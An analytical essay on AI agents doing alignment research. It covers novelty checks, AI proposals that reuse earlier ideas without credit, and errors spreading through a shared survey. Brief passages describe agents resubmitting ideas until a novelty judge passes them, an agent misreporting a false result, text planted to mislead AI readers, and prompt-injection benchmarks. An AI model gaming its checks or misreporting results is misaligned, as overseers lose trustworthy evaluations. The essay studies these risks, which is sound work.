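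Newer models recognise an old idea much better when they are given the original paper. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 new-looking proposals and ran novelty checks from several research systems on them, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each check compared a proposal with a fixed set of up to 20 papers, first with the original paper included and then without it. They also ran the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that were new relative to the papers supplied and that researchers later carried out at least in part, so a good check would reject few of them.

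| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected, original included | Disguised papers rejected, original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 52% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 4% |
| ARC (compares words only) | 85 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0% |
| ClaimNov (Liu and colleagues' own) | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

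The AI Scientist's check caught every disguised paper in this test, though it had missed well-known techniques in the earlier one. The two tests used different models, but the improvement also suggests that much of the original problem was in the search, which Liu and colleagues replaced. Finding the right paper in a set of 20 is far easier than finding it in the whole literature. If a search found the sources of 53% of old ideas, the best rate in the *Idea2Prior* test, and the check caught 97% of those ideas, it would catch only about half of all old ideas.

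ClaimNov does better partly because it breaks a proposal into separate claims about the problem, method, resources and results. One model rates from 1 to 5 how fully earlier papers cover each claim, and a stronger model uses the ratings to judge the whole proposal. When Liu and colleagues instead rejected any proposal with a central claim that seemed old, they rejected 57% of the ideas that were later realised, up from 1.5%. Most alignment methods also combine old parts with something new, so a claim-by-claim report would be more useful than a single verdict. These results call for caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises and the ideas as well as judging them.

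An agent can also reuse ideas from a paper that its search never found, because the paper may be in the model's training data. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-generated proposals and papers. The experts judged 12 (24%) to be copies of earlier methods or largely borrowed from them without credit, and the original authors confirmed this. Including unconfirmed cases raises the figure to 36%.

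Most of the documents came from Si and colleagues' system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its built-in filter removed only about 1% of proposals, and all the closest copies had passed a filter of this kind. The version that Liu and colleagues tested rejected almost everything, so the strictness of such a filter depends heavily on the model and the papers it is given. The experts did not read human proposals under the same instructions, so the 24% figure does not show that AI systems copy more than people do.

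Mathematics offers a larger record of rediscovery. A public website lists over 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on this list roughly means at least one mathematician looked for a published solution and found none. AI systems have since solved many of the problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of them, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

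*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about 60 problems that AI solved largely on its own and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For about 25 more, people found such work only after the AI had solved the problem. So nearly three in ten of these apparently new solutions had a precedent, and the share can only rise as people keep looking. After an AI solved Erdős problem 728, a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions to other problems searched for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that one may still exist, since nobody can prove its absence.

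Alignment agents will probably have a higher rate of undetected rediscovery than agents working on Erdős problems. An Erdős problem has a fixed statement to look up and a community that searches for earlier solutions, whereas an alignment method can appear under several names or in a forum post. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes the same difficulty in drug research, where laboratory papers may describe a mechanism in biochemical terms and trial reports may describe it in clinical terms. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends searching papers, preprints, patents, databases and the information sources available to the model.

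A novelty check becomes less reliable when an agent can keep trying until it passes. Chen and colleagues ran two extra experiments in which agents could train a method only if a language model with web search rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The agents could resubmit without limit. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, but the team does not report testing the judge on ideas whose history was known. If such a judge missed the precedent for 5% of old ideas, an agent that submitted 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) warns that automated research could end up optimising for ideas that only look new.

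Zyskind found that models often make the opposite error, describing an unstudied question as mostly answered. An agent that relied on such a description might drop a useful experiment.

### How a misread result becomes a bad experiment

Chen and colleagues' agents usually lose little by trying a wrong recipe. When the score doesn't improve, the agent moves on to another of the roughly 150 methods in a run.

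A wrong report that something *doesn't* work is harder to correct, because the agents may never try it. For example, the human proposal on deception avoided preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, partly because a published experiment had found that it could lower a model's refusal rate from 74% to 33%. If the proposal's author had misread that paper, testing the proposal would not have revealed the mistake.

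Experiments mislead most when they use the wrong measure. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. The winning method achieved 71% of the possible gain on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two other benchmarks for the same misbehaviour. An agent that had read only about the first benchmark would have reported a success.

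In the main study, people chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, so an error in the survey could not change how the agents were scored. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents to design their own measures eventually, and warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a flaw in such a measure would spread to all later research that optimises against it.

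Poor reading can also leave a false result unchallenged. E-fold cross-validation tests a model with fewer repetitions than the standard procedure, to save energy. In the test by Beel and colleagues, the AI Scientist mistakenly kept the number of repetitions fixed, did not rerun the standard procedure, and reported that e-fold performed better. By design, e-fold can save energy but can't perform better. A coding mistake produced the false result, but a system that had read the existing papers would have had good reason to doubt it.

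### One wrong entry, five agents

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of misreading a certain paper. If five agents read it separately and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong one time in 100,000. If they all rely on one survey entry with the same 10% chance of error, all five will be wrong one time in ten. The average number of mistaken agents is the same, but when the shared entry is wrong, no agent disagrees with it. Five copies of one model would often misread a paper in the same way, so separate reading helps less than this calculation suggests.

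Nobody seems to have put a false entry into a survey and counted how many agents build on it. The closest evidence is how similar the agents' methods became. On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a well-known 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature, but the agents could have taken these methods from the survey, from memory or from one another.

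Starting the agents from different sources had little lasting effect on how varied their methods were. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the team gave each of five agents a different human idea. Their methods were more varied at first than those of agents who shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

The agents may have converged because they found what works. On two of the ten misbehaviours, they began with ordinary fine-tuning and switched to preference training once it scored better. Agents can therefore use measured results to correct an initial choice, if somebody tries the alternative and the measure is sound.

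Someone can deliberately cause errors by planting misleading text on a web page or in a paper that an AI agent reads, and other agents could then pick up those errors from a shared survey.

### Where no experiment can expose a bad source

An agent that misreads a paper while testing whether a training method reduces reward hacking on a set of benchmarks will probably get a poor score. If the agent is instead working out whether reward hacking in small models shows that more capable models will deceive their developers, the misreading becomes a premise in an argument, and finding the mistake requires somebody to read the paper and judge what it implies.

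Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear success criteria "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy". One of their examples of a fuzzy task is deciding what a research paper implies, which is a large part of any literature review. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an agent on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

The danger is greatest when somebody combines many results into an overall judgement that a new AI system is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each halve the odds. If we treat the papers as independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and provide no evidence if it is. The probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A review that reports all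 ten findings correctly but omits their shared assumption would hide this difference.

In most sciences, later work eventually corrects mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Basing an agent's judgement on a few key papers would make it easier to check, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice of papers.

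The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are few and slow. Carlsmith thinks developers should automate empirical alignment research first, because people have a good record of evaluating empirical science. Developers could then use the automated research to improve how people evaluate conceptual work, for instance by testing which kinds of AI assistance help people judge difficult research.

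Chen and colleagues' results support the first part of this plan. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the misbehaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. But the agents' methods also improved on the untrained model for all ten misbehaviours on a held-out benchmark.

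They did this with a survey that, as far as the published account shows, nobody had checked. For such tasks, a full check might not be worth its cost, because trying a doubtful method can be cheaper than checking its sources. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, and a method cost at most around $6 in model fees, excluding GPU time. Reading the five papers a method cites, at seven minutes each, would cost about $88 at the $150 an hour that the study paid its researchers.

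Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. agree that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than empirical research. They differ more on how much judgement empirical work requires. Carlsmith compares it to ordinary science, while Bowkis et al. point out that even a routine test requires deciding which behaviour to look for and how to interpret the result. The single-benchmark experiment supports their point, because its result looked excellent until somebody chose other benchmarks.

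How well an agent reads the literature is an empirical question. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. People can evaluate a literature review by checking it against the papers it cites, and evaluate the process by inspecting the agent's search logs and testing the same agent on reviews whose relevant papers are already known. Evaluating the process matters more as agents produce more reviews than people can check.

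Bowkis and colleagues also propose a way to test condensed versions of a large collection of research. One agent would write a few new research outputs meant to capture the collection's findings, and another would try to predict the collection's conclusions from those outputs alone. Poor predictions would expose a version that dropped important limits or contrary results. The test would not show whether the original conclusions were right or whether the collection included every relevant paper.
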